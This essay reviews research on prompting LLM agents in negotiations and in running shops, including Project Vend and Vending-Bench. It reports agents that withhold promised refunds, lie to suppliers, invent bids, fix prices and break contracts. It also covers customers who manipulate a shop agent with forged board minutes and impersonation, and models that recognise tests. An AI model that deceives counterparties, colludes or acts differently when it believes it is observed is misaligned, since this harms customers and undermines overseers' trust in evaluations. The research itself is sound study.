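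Liang and Xu's own benchmark also accounts for the buyer's private knowledge of demand and for sellers making the first offer. It predicts buyer shares of about 91% and 13% in these two situations, while the agents averaged 70.9% and 40.2%. The shares differed in the predicted direction, but by about 31 percentage points instead of 78.

This response accounts for patience's 90% share of the explained variation, but that share depends partly on the values tested. At a δ of 0.4, a deal loses 60% of its value with each round of delay, which would be unusual in commerce. Patience would probably have explained much less if the experiment had compared only δ values of 0.8 and 0.9.

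A bigger difficulty is that both agents had both discount factors. When the prompt made a buyer impatient, the seller also had that information and could hold out for more. A firm can write its own agent's prompt, but it normally can't add the same statement to its counterparty's. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of stated patience when only one side has that information.

Liang and Xu tested whether principals should tell their agents the truth about the cost of delay. For a principal whose true δ was 0.9, they compared profits when the prompt gave δ as 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, using the true value to calculate profit in each case. All nine models did best on average with 0.9 as sellers, but as buyers only four did, and the other five did best with a lower figure. GPT-4o-mini gained about $278 per negotiation with 0.7 in the prompt, and GPT-5-mini gained about $234.

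Averaged over all models and conditions, the best stated-patience setting earned buyers about $75 more than the truthful setting, and sellers about $18 more. These averages are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of three settings for each condition after seeing the results, and each setting had only 15 negotiations per condition. If profits varied between runs with a standard deviation of $300, picking the best of three would show an average gain of about $65 even if stated patience had no effect. However, separate tests gave clear evidence that stated patience did have an effect.

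### Does stated patience change losses?

Patience may also affect how often a weak model makes loss-making deals. Liang and Xu ran 540 negotiations with no discount factors in the prompt and compared them with negotiations in which both sides had a discount factor (δ) of 0.9. The table shows the share of agreements that lost money for one side. The middle column is derived from the overall rates in the main experiment.

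| Model | Both sides at 0.9 | Other three patience settings | No patience stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | About 31% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | About 21% | 12% |

GPT-4o-mini made losing deals much more often when both sides were patient than under the other settings. The difference of 23 percentage points is about three standard errors, although it stands out partly because it is the largest of the available differences. It may help explain why GPT-4o-mini's principal gained so much from understating its patience as a buyer, since the truthful setting had the most losses. Qwen2.5-14B's rate of losing deals did not change comparably.

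Removing patience from the prompt reduced the combined rate for the three baseline models from 22.4% to 16.5%, but the change was not statistically significant, with an approximate 95% interval from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 3. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability, not the structure of its prompt, determines whether it accepts losing contracts. The ranking of models supports this conclusion, since GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate in every column and the stronger models stayed at or near zero. But GPT-4o-mini's rate seems to depend a good deal on what the prompt says about patience.

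Agents respond more to some statements about bargaining in a prompt than to others. Liang and Xu also told agents that whoever makes an offer gets a larger share than whoever responds. Yet buyers' share of the profit was only slightly larger when they made the first offer (54.1%) than when they didn't (52.8%).

### Bargaining without messages

Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with numerical offers only, so tone couldn't influence the counterparty. The buyer's average share across all models rose only from 53.5% to 54.8%, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

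Without messages, the buyer's share rose from 39.8% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini. It fell from 51.4% to 45.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3-Pro's share also fell slightly (p = 0.033), but with nine comparisons, the chance of at least one result that strong by luck is about one in four. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

Liang and Xu conclude that the differences between providers persist without messages. Alibaba's Qwen models remained the most favourable to buyers, with an average share of about 67%, but OpenAI's models overtook Google's. The simple average for OpenAI's models rose from 40% to 52%, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini, while Google's fell from 50% to 46%.

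For some models, then, messages substantially affect who gets the profit. An instruction about tone might not have the same effect, because messages also contain arguments and claims about demand, and the experiment removed messages from both sides at once. In the five other models, an instruction to be aggressive could still have an effect by changing the numbers they offer.

### Telling agents to refuse bad contracts

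Telling an agent to accept only good deals seems a more direct way to prevent losses. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the paper's main setting, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract covering 11 weeks of payments and deliveries. If they don't agree, both keep the money they started with.

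The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts were not mutually beneficial: at least one side could expect to do worse than with no deal. This is a high rate for strong models using high reasoning effort. These contracts were concentrated in the two most uncertain environments, where ingredient prices varied, some ingredients never arrived and others spoiled. In the four easier environments, every pairing of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

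In the harder of these two environments, an agent could miss a loss if it considered only ingredient prices. Suppose a portion of soup needs one tomato, which costs $2 or $3 with equal probability, and the customer values the soup at $3. The average price of a tomato is $2.50, but a caterer that orders four receives two, three or four with equal probability and pays for all four. It therefore pays an average of $10 for an average of three tomatoes, or $3.33 each, even before any spoil. The caterer can reduce this cost by buying more when prices are low, but only if the contract leaves room for it to do so.

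The 15.1% figure assumes that both sides try to keep to the contract and stop only if the other breaks it. A caterer that expected to abandon a bad contract might lose less than the calculation implies. This is realistic, because in separate tests Claude Opus 5, acting as a supplier, broke contracts in 42% of games with a cooperative customer.

Sajja and colleagues then added one instruction at a time to the negotiation prompts. One was for both agents to accept only contracts they expected to increase their utility. Another was not to accept a contract worse than any they had already been offered. A third was to consider contingency clauses, which set out what happens if, for example, a delivery falls short. Only the advice about contingencies had a significant effect. The agents included more of these clauses, but the contracts were hardly more likely to be fulfilled.

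The instruction to accept only beneficial contracts mostly repeated the agents' existing goal of maximizing utility or profit, and it didn't help them work out what a contract was worth. An agent that thinks tomatoes cost $2.50 will accept a losing price without realizing it, even when instructed not to lose money. Still, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. With 159 agreements in each condition, a simple comparison would miss a halving of the 15.1% rate about 40% of the time.

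The second instruction addressed what Sajja and colleagues call acceptance regret, in which an agent accepts a contract after passing over a better one. This happened in up to 27.8% of cases for customers and up to 31.5% for suppliers, depending on the model. An agent can still profit from such a contract. Suppose a seller with a cost of $80 turns down $100 in the hope of $110, then eventually accepts $95 and makes $15. If it had followed the added instruction, it would have refused $95 and might have made nothing, so an agent may serve its principal better by ignoring the instruction.

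Sajja and colleagues also described the same contracts as hotel cleaning, with all sums multiplied by 100, and as computer services for an AI company, with all sums multiplied by 1,000. Acceptance regret remained substantial in a high-uncertainty environment. These rewordings are close to equivalent, but the researchers combined the results for customers and suppliers, so opposite changes in the two roles could have cancelled out.

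### Instructions that agents can check

Other instructions did have large effects when agents had to carry out a contract. Under the original prompts, the models broke contracts with cooperative counterparties in 16% to 90% of games. As the customer, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. When Sajja and colleagues told agents to avoid breaking the contract, or warned them that breaking it would lose them future business, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

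These results may differ from those of the failed advice about bad contracts because an agent can more easily check its own compliance with these instructions. A customer knows whether it has made the final payment, but a supplier has to estimate prices, deliveries and spoilage over several weeks to know whether a contract loses money. The warning about future business also changes the stated payoffs, so its effect isn't due to obedience alone.

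Following these instructions can reduce a supplier's profits. Under the original prompt, Claude Opus 5 sometimes stopped supplying when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. A supplier told never to break a contract would continue at a loss. With both additions to the prompt, the suppliers' profits fell well below those of a program that maximized profit while keeping its contracts.

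A numerical limit could also make a ban on losses easier to check. According to Liang and Xu, the suppliers in Chen and Huang's study needed guidance on their minimum profit to behave stably, and GPT-4o-mini made most of its losing deals when it had to calculate the limit itself.

A single price limit isn't always enough, because the right limit can depend on the quantity. In Liang and Xu's contracts, a buyer with low demand can pay up to about $1,750 for 30 units, $2,161 for 40 and $2,350 for 50 without expecting a loss, so a limit calculated for 40 units would be too high for 30. The prompt would need to give a limit for each quantity, or the agent would need a tool that calculates the limit for each offer.

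I therefore expect an exact limit to prevent more losses than an instruction to be aggressive, at least for models that miscalculate. There is better evidence that stating a model's patience or giving it a complete strategy changes how the two sides divide a profit. The case for limits rests mostly on comparisons between studies. A direct test would give several models the same losing offers under three prompts: one with only the profit formula, one that adds a ban on losses, and one that adds both the ban and the correct limit.

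## What happens when agents run a business for months?

The experiments described so far tested agents in short negotiations, games or a single market. An agent that runs a shop deals with the same customers for weeks, and they can repeat a request until it gives in. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The prompt told Claude to make a profit, but the shop lost money.

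### A shop with a profit goal

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, quotes part of the agent's system prompt, including the lines "Your task is to generate profits from it" and "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". The quoted lines set no minimum price and don't mention discounts. The agent chose the stock, found suppliers on the web, set prices and talked to customers over the workplace messaging service Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

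Customers soon asked for cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold some for less than it paid. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes to resell at a loss. Anthropic plots the shop's value over time but doesn't give the total loss.

The agent also handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. A discount of that size causes a loss only if the normal price is less than a third above cost. For example, a drink that costs $2.50 and normally sells for $3 would lose 25 cents.

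In some of its worst decisions, the agent missed a chance to profit. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online in the US. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, and so passed up about $85 in profit.

### Was it too helpful?

Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it "far too willing" to grant requests for things like discounts. This explains the discounts better than it explains selling the cubes at a loss, because an agent that doesn't know what a cube costs can lose money on it even while trying to make a profit. The remedy for that problem is to show the agent the cost.

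The discounts are harder to explain by missing information. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Forgetting might explain why the agent resumed the discounts, but not why it agreed to them in the first place. The shop's history was too long for the model to process at once, and the agent depended on its own notes, so it could have lost the decision if it didn't write it down.

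Testing the helpfulness explanation would require comparing versions of the same model with different training, as Bergemann and colleagues did in their negotiations. The shop had only one model, one prompt and one run, so we can't separate the effect of the model's training from that of the rest of the setup.

Evidence from other offices suggests the problem wasn't specific to Sonnet 3.7. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. The agents running them used six language models and served more than 500 customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes all the agents as very sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and says none made a meaningful profit. The report doesn't give loss rates by model, so we can't tell whether some models gave away more than others.

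Andon Labs also lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake. An agent can easily check whether it is giving a discount, so an instruction can fail even when it is easy to check. In the contract experiments by Sajja and colleagues, telling agents not to break a contract worked, but those agents didn't have customers urging them day after day to make an exception.

### Why did the second phase go better?

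The shop did better after Anthropic and Andon Labs changed it, though the improvement had many possible causes. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Instructions | Make a profit and avoid bankruptcy | Revised; check costs and delivery times before quoting |
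| Tools | Web search, email, notes, price changes | Purchase costs shown with the stock, customer records, a web browser, payment links, reminders |
| Roles | One agent | Separate agents added as chief executive and as maker of custom merchandise |
| Locations | San Francisco | Second machine in San Francisco; shops in New York and London |
| Customers | Pressed for discounts | Gradually tired of doing so |

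Suppose the share of sales made at a loss fell from 20% to 5%. Either the new model or the new prompt alone might have caused the drop. The changes may also have depended on one another. For example, an instruction to check costs before quoting and a display of those costs may each do little without the other. Treating just the model, instructions, tools and roles as either old or new gives 16 possible combinations, and comparing the first phase with the end of the second covers two of them.

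The changes didn't all come at once, so we can compare the weeks before and after some of them. But Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases and that the team kept adjusting the setup throughout. Customers were also losing interest in asking for deals, which would have reduced losses even if nothing else had changed.

Anthropic says the procedure for checking prices and delivery times was one of its most effective changes. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, as expected if the agent had been guessing before. This supports the view that missing information caused some of the early losses. The display of purchase costs resembles the notice that would help distinguish miscalculation from a preference for agreement, but Anthropic introduced it with other changes and did not measure its effect separately.

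A single measure of generosity can be misleading. After the chief executive agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. In a hypothetical shop, 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10 would cost $300. If discounts fell to 20 and refunds rose to 30, the cost would rise to $340. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite the chief executive agent.

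That agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper but had a different role and stricter targets. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The leniency persisted under considerably different instructions, which is some evidence that it came from the model. The evidence would be stronger if another model had judged the same requests and refused more of them.

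### When customers add to the prompt

An agent running a business reads its customers' messages as well as the system prompt written by the firm that deploys it. One customer of an Andon Labs shop asked the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, to include scores for "trust" and "business" in every message. The agent later started a "happy hour" in which $1 bought $50 of store credit. Another customer asked for 1,000 of these $50 credits for $1,000. The agent at first thought he wanted $1,000 of credit. After he corrected it, the agent restated the deal as $50,000 of credit for $1,000, called it "an incredible business investment" and let him pay with the credit he was buying.

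Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, which is the face value of a promise rather than money that left the account. The agent later cancelled orders from the promotion, after someone asked whether it was financially viable and the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance.

The agent had the correct figures in front of it, so miscalculation can't explain why it agreed. Its choice looks like a preference for agreement, but the agent may have been pursuing a second goal that its principal never set. Andon Labs notes that it seemed far more focused on the scores, which came from a customer, than on profit. Giving it the same offer in a new conversation without the scores would show how much they mattered.

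According to Andon Labs, reminding agents of their profit goal and asking whether a plan was feasible helped counter exploitative requests. This suggests that the original instruction loses influence as customer messages accumulate. The company could test this by sending the same reminder at random times and comparing the discounts that follow with those given at other times.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* put more pressure on the agent when Anthropic let them test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. They found creative ways to get free goods. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and that its purchases included a PlayStation 5, wine and live fish.

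In the newspaper's own account, one reporter gave the agent a forged document that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newsroom. She also produced fake minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended all for-profit sales and the chief executive agent's power to approve decisions.

An agent that believes such a document may give goods away because it thinks its principal has ordered it to, not because it prefers to agree. In a similar case at one of Andon Labs' shops, people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The sale failed only because a human had to approve the purchase. A firmer tone in the prompt would do little against this kind of fraud. Identity checks would help, as would a minimum price, set in the checkout software, that the agent cannot change.

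The newsroom test had one advantage over the office shop, because customers from the same group tried both setups. But the setups still differed in several ways, and reporters who had beaten the first had learned how to approach the second.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Each run starts with $500, and the agent pays a $2 daily fee, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

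The Vending-Bench prompt tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance after a year. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average balance of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to send it. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut.

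In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When one rival ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%.

Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented supplier bids and ignored complaints from customers who wanted refunds. The three models in the July contest also agreed on prices, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Both articles link Opus 5's record average of $11,182 to the contest, but TechFeed reports it as the average of five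 solo runs. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 came second in the contest with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

### From giveaways to withheld refunds

Withholding a refund and refusing a discount are different decisions. A customer who asks for a refund has already paid, so an agent could keep that money and still sell the next item below cost. The reports on Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 don't give the share of money-losing offers that either model accepted, so they don't show whether "whatever it takes" made a generous agent ruthless.

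The payoffs also differ between the simulation and an office shop. If the simulation doesn't penalize unpaid refunds, withholding a $3.50 refund raises the final balance by that amount. In an office shop, a customer who doesn't get a refund may stop buying or tell colleagues, so paying it can earn more in the long run. An agent that pays refunds in the office but refuses them in the simulation could therefore be pursuing profit in both.

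The benchmark's prompt doesn't make every model ruthless. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price fixing than in earlier Claude models and none of their deception. Opus 4.8 was also much worse at running the business. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership", and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. These bad purchases come closer to accepted losses than anything reported for Opus 4.6, even though the test's goal is to maximize the bank balance.

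Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five contests between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The contests do suggest real differences between models, but they measure willingness to collude, not willingness to accept a loss.

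### What would isolate the prompt?

The office shop and the simulation differ in too many ways to attribute the change in behavior to the wording.

| Factor | Office shop, first phase | Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer and more capable Claude models |
| Goal in the prompt | "Generate profits" | "Whatever it takes" to maximize the final balance |
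| Customers | Anthropic employees, many trying to trick the agent | Simulated |
| Money and goods | Real | Simulated |
| Length | About a month | A simulated year |
| Runs | One | Five per model |

The agents sometimes also knew that their customers weren't real, which may have affected how they treated them.

The most useful test would replace the sentence containing "whatever it takes" with "Your task is to generate profits" and keep the model, tools, customers and suppliers the same. Andon Labs does not appear to have published such a test, but it has rerun the benchmark with different amounts of reasoning. Opus 4.8 did much better at the "High" setting than at "Max", while Fable 5 scored about the same at every setting. A change of prompt could also affect models differently.

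Anthropic seems to expect the prompt's effect to differ between models. Claudius Papirus, in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, paraphrases the company's advice to take more care with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when a prompt asks for single-minded pursuit of a narrow goal. Testing for this difference would require running an earlier model under both prompts as well.

The contest gives another reason to vary the prompt. *Andon Labs*, a summary of that company's part in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the contest prompt warned agents that only the most profitable would keep operating and the others would be shut down. A rerun should change this threat or the "whatever it takes" sentence, but not both at once.

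Replacing "whatever it takes" with "generate profits" changes the instruction itself, because the original wording can be read as permission to ignore limits that the milder wording leaves in place. The experiment would show how much the agent's conduct depends on what its principal asks for. To measure a framing effect as well, Andon Labs could add a third prompt that states the original goal in different words, such as "Use any means necessary to end the year with the highest possible bank balance".

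Five runs per prompt would be enough to detect only a very large effect. If the milder prompt reduced the share of runs with a price agreement from 75% to 33%, an experiment would need roughly 20 to 25 runs per prompt to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Losses would be easier to study, because a single run contains many sales and purchases. Andon Labs would need to calculate how often the agent accepts a loss, because the final balance also reflects missed sales and poor stocking.

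## What can a benchmark result say about other settings?

A benchmark score from one fixed prompt measures the model, prompt and harness together. Claude Opus 5 earned its record balance in Vending-Bench 2 with the benchmark's instructions, tools and simulated customers, and we can't tell from the balance alone how much each of them contributed. A firm that wants to know how the model would handle its own purchasing has to extrapolate from that result to a different prompt, software and counterparties.

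The software that reads an agent's replies can affect the agent's score. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bargain over two goods in ordinary prose. The software recorded 27 agreements in 30 negotiations. The researchers read the other three conversations and found that in two of them the agents had agreed without writing "ACCEPT" in the required format. In an earlier run, a less reliable version of the software recorded a success rate of only 70%. A test that measures losses would, with the same fault, miss any losing deals among the agreements it failed to detect.

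### What a fixed prompt makes comparable

If each developer wrote its own prompt for a benchmark, a difference between two models' scores might reflect the prompt writers' skill. Using the same prompt and harness for every model rules out that explanation and lets other researchers repeat the test on later models.

Such a comparison shows only that model A accepted fewer losing offers than model B under this prompt and harness. With enough runs, the difference should reappear when someone repeats the test. That may be all a firm needs if it plans to use the same prompt and software. But the ranking may not hold under other prompts, for example if the designers tested draft prompts on model A and chose one that suited it.

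### How much does a test without a loss rule out?

Suppose an agent refuses $70 for a part that costs $80 in all 300 runs of one prompt. Its true loss-acceptance rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptance in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.) At a 1% rate, an agent that received 10,000 such offers a year would accept about 100 and lose about $1,000, so even this bound may be too loose for a busy agent. The bound also applies only to the offer and prompt in the test. If the tester has turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, the formula doesn't apply, because the 300 runs may be one answer repeated 300 times.

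The same formula works for prompts. Suppose a share f of all reasonable prompts would lead the agent to accept losses. The chance that five randomly chosen prompts include none of them is (1 − f)⁵. If f is 45%, that chance is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. So if the agent accepts no losses in a test of five such prompts, up to about 45% of reasonable prompts might still lead it to do so, at 95% confidence.

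| Randomly sampled prompts, none with a loss | Share of prompts that might still produce losses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 20 | Up to 14% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

More runs of the same five prompts don't reduce the 45%. Running each prompt 3,000 times instead of 300 would lower the upper bound on that prompt's loss-acceptance rate from 1% to 0.1%, but even a million runs would establish only that those five prompts are safe.

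The figures in the table assume that the tester runs each prompt often enough to notice if it produces losses. A single run would usually miss a prompt under which the agent accepts 10% of losing offers. If a tester runs 300 random prompts once each and sees no loss, the 1% bounds the average loss-acceptance rate across all prompts, not the share of prompts that ever cause a loss. Also, five prompts that one researcher wrote in the same style are not a random sample of what a firm's staff might write.

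The test does not rule out a figure as high as 45%, but this is not an estimate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed only the presentation of several games, for example by listing two actions in the opposite order. The behaviour of small open-weight models changed significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, and in one of those a model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. If most rewordings have little effect and a few have a large effect, a test of five prompts can easily miss those few.

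GPT-4's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed from published charts, are an extreme example. The model cooperated in none of 300 runs when the prompt described a business meeting, which puts an upper bound of 1% on its cooperation rate for that prompt. It cooperated in 296 of 300 when the prompt described friends who wanted a compromise, a description that comes close to asking for cooperation. Nobody could have predicted this by running the business prompt more often. The model is old, however, and the study measured cooperation, not losses.

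Some economic decisions carry over between prompts better than others. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic tasks, all with the same payoffs. Using a model's choices under some descriptions, they fitted a formula that predicted those choices from the payoffs. They then applied it to a new description and compared the result with that of a formula fitted to the new description. Their measure of the difference runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. For four models, it averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.48 for the ultimatum game, in which one player accepts or refuses another's offer.

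The measure is a worst-case bound, so 0.48 doesn't mean that 48% of choices changed. By a milder measure, the description a model read explained only about 8% more of the variation in its choices than the payoffs did, or 3% when the model reasoned step by step first. But asking for reasoning made the ultimatum results carry over less well. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, did well in its three tasks, but these didn't include the ultimatum game or the other tasks about sharing and trust.

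### Does the test measure what its name claims?

Researchers call this question construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The paper reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% included a definition of what they measured, but only 53% included evidence that they measured it, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

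A test called "economic rationality" might mostly measure general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when statistical methods infer a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, those abilities are often little more than a proxy for model size. To show that a test of losses measures a preference for agreement rather than general ability, researchers would need to find that its scores rise and fall with other signs of that preference, such as conceding too early, and not just with arithmetic scores.

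Familiar games raise a further doubt, because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues (2025) had groups of agents settle on shared names. In reply, Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that agents could produce the same results merely by having learned about such experiments.

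Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the payoffs of the ultimatum game. Normally, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who refused got 40 points (an outside option), so accepting 37 meant losing 3. Bin Tareaf offered 12 small open-weight models a fixed list of amounts from 10 to 50 points.

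Only one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, set its limit correctly, refusing offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepting offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that Qwen3-32B had memorized the human limit of about a third. However, the model showed no such limit in the standard game, where a memorized limit should have been clearest, so it may instead have judged the altered payoffs imprecisely.

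The fixed list of offers was essential because, when the models had played against copies of themselves, seven of nine never received an offer between 30 and 40 points, the only range where following the human limit leads to a different answer from following the altered payoffs. The models' answers about whether they recognized the game didn't predict how they played. The study shows that a familiar game can hide a failure to weigh the outside option, but its models ran on a single consumer graphics card, and leading models may do much better.

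### How tests differ from real work

All 40 of Dong and colleagues' descriptions state the payoffs outright. In real work, an agent may have to find them, as in Dong and colleagues' example of a loan application that lists income and debts among biographical details that shouldn't affect the decision. The agent in Anthropic's shop sold tungsten cubes at a loss without checking what they cost. A low loss-acceptance rate with stated payoffs shows that an agent can compare numbers in its prompt, but not that it will look for missing ones. A tester could test for this by moving the $80 cost from the prompt to an invoice that the agent has to open.

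Counterparties in benchmarks are often simple programs or cooperative agents. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) compared two methods of choosing an agent's strategy, one of which used extra information about the structure of behaviour in the game. In bargaining, the extra information lowered the average score in simulation, but its estimated effect against live opponents was positive. The effect in simulation was tiny and the two experiments used different measures, so this is only weak evidence that results against simulated opponents can mislead. Hostile counterparties may make a bigger difference. Albayaydh and Zhao cite Xia and colleagues (2024), who found that models systematically departed from rational negotiation when the other side used adversarial tactics.

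Most tests also use simulated money. A language model can receive the same text whether the money is real or not, so payment can't motivate it as it does a human volunteer. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) removed the description of payment from its prompts and found that a GPT model's consistency score fell by only 0.004. The score is 1 when no choices contradict one another.

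The size of imaginary sums can have a larger effect. In the same study, a Qwen model's score for risky choices was 0.93 when the stakes were 10 times larger and 0.80 when they were 1,000 times larger. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing only the units altered Grok's cooperation by up to 64 percentage points, and that the five models tested often moved in opposite directions. A test with prices of $70 and $80 therefore may not predict how a firm's agent will behave when it trades in thousands of dollars, even if the proportions are the same. Real money also attracts people who want to cheat the agent, and a simulation may not include them.

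Cooperation can also change between versions of a model. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while its successor Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation between model generations and between providers.

Changing the model can matter even when the measured results stay the same. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so each agent's best strategy was to bid its own value. The agent that valued the item at 90 won every auction with either of two Llama models. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. A bid of 100 does no harm if the next-highest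 bid is 65, but if a rival bids 95, the agent pays 95 for an item worth 90, a risk that would not show up in a count of losses in these auctions.

Many firms have rules that can stop a bad deal. If an agent accepts 5% of losing offers and a manager catches nine in ten of those deals, only 0.5% of losing offers turn into losses. A test without the manager would measure the agent's behaviour correctly but overstate the firm's losses tenfold.

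Software can do some of this checking. Albayaydh and Zhao placed a program between two negotiating agents to send back any message that broke the rules of the negotiation. The program made the results less variable for both models but hardly changed the average. Its rules covered things like the order of turns, but not whether a deal lost money. A rule against selling below cost would be easy to add if the program knew the cost.

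### Agents that recognize a test

Many models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts, drawn from 13 benchmarks, from transcripts of ordinary use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, was above 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in the internal activity of six models.

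Neither result shows that models act differently when they notice a test, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled robots in simulated hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But an obvious hazard could make a model both suspect a test and act carefully, so the suspicion may not have caused the caution. The study found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model poured the liquid because it decided that it was in a test and that pouring was probably the expected action.

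*Trilemma* (2026), which put agents in conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, found that agents that voiced suspicion of being tested behaved only slightly differently from agents that didn't. Most of the difference arose because the models that voiced suspicion more often also behaved differently in general. It remains hard to dismiss the possibility that test awareness affects a particular model's behavior. According to Fortune (2025), the testing organization Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being in a test.

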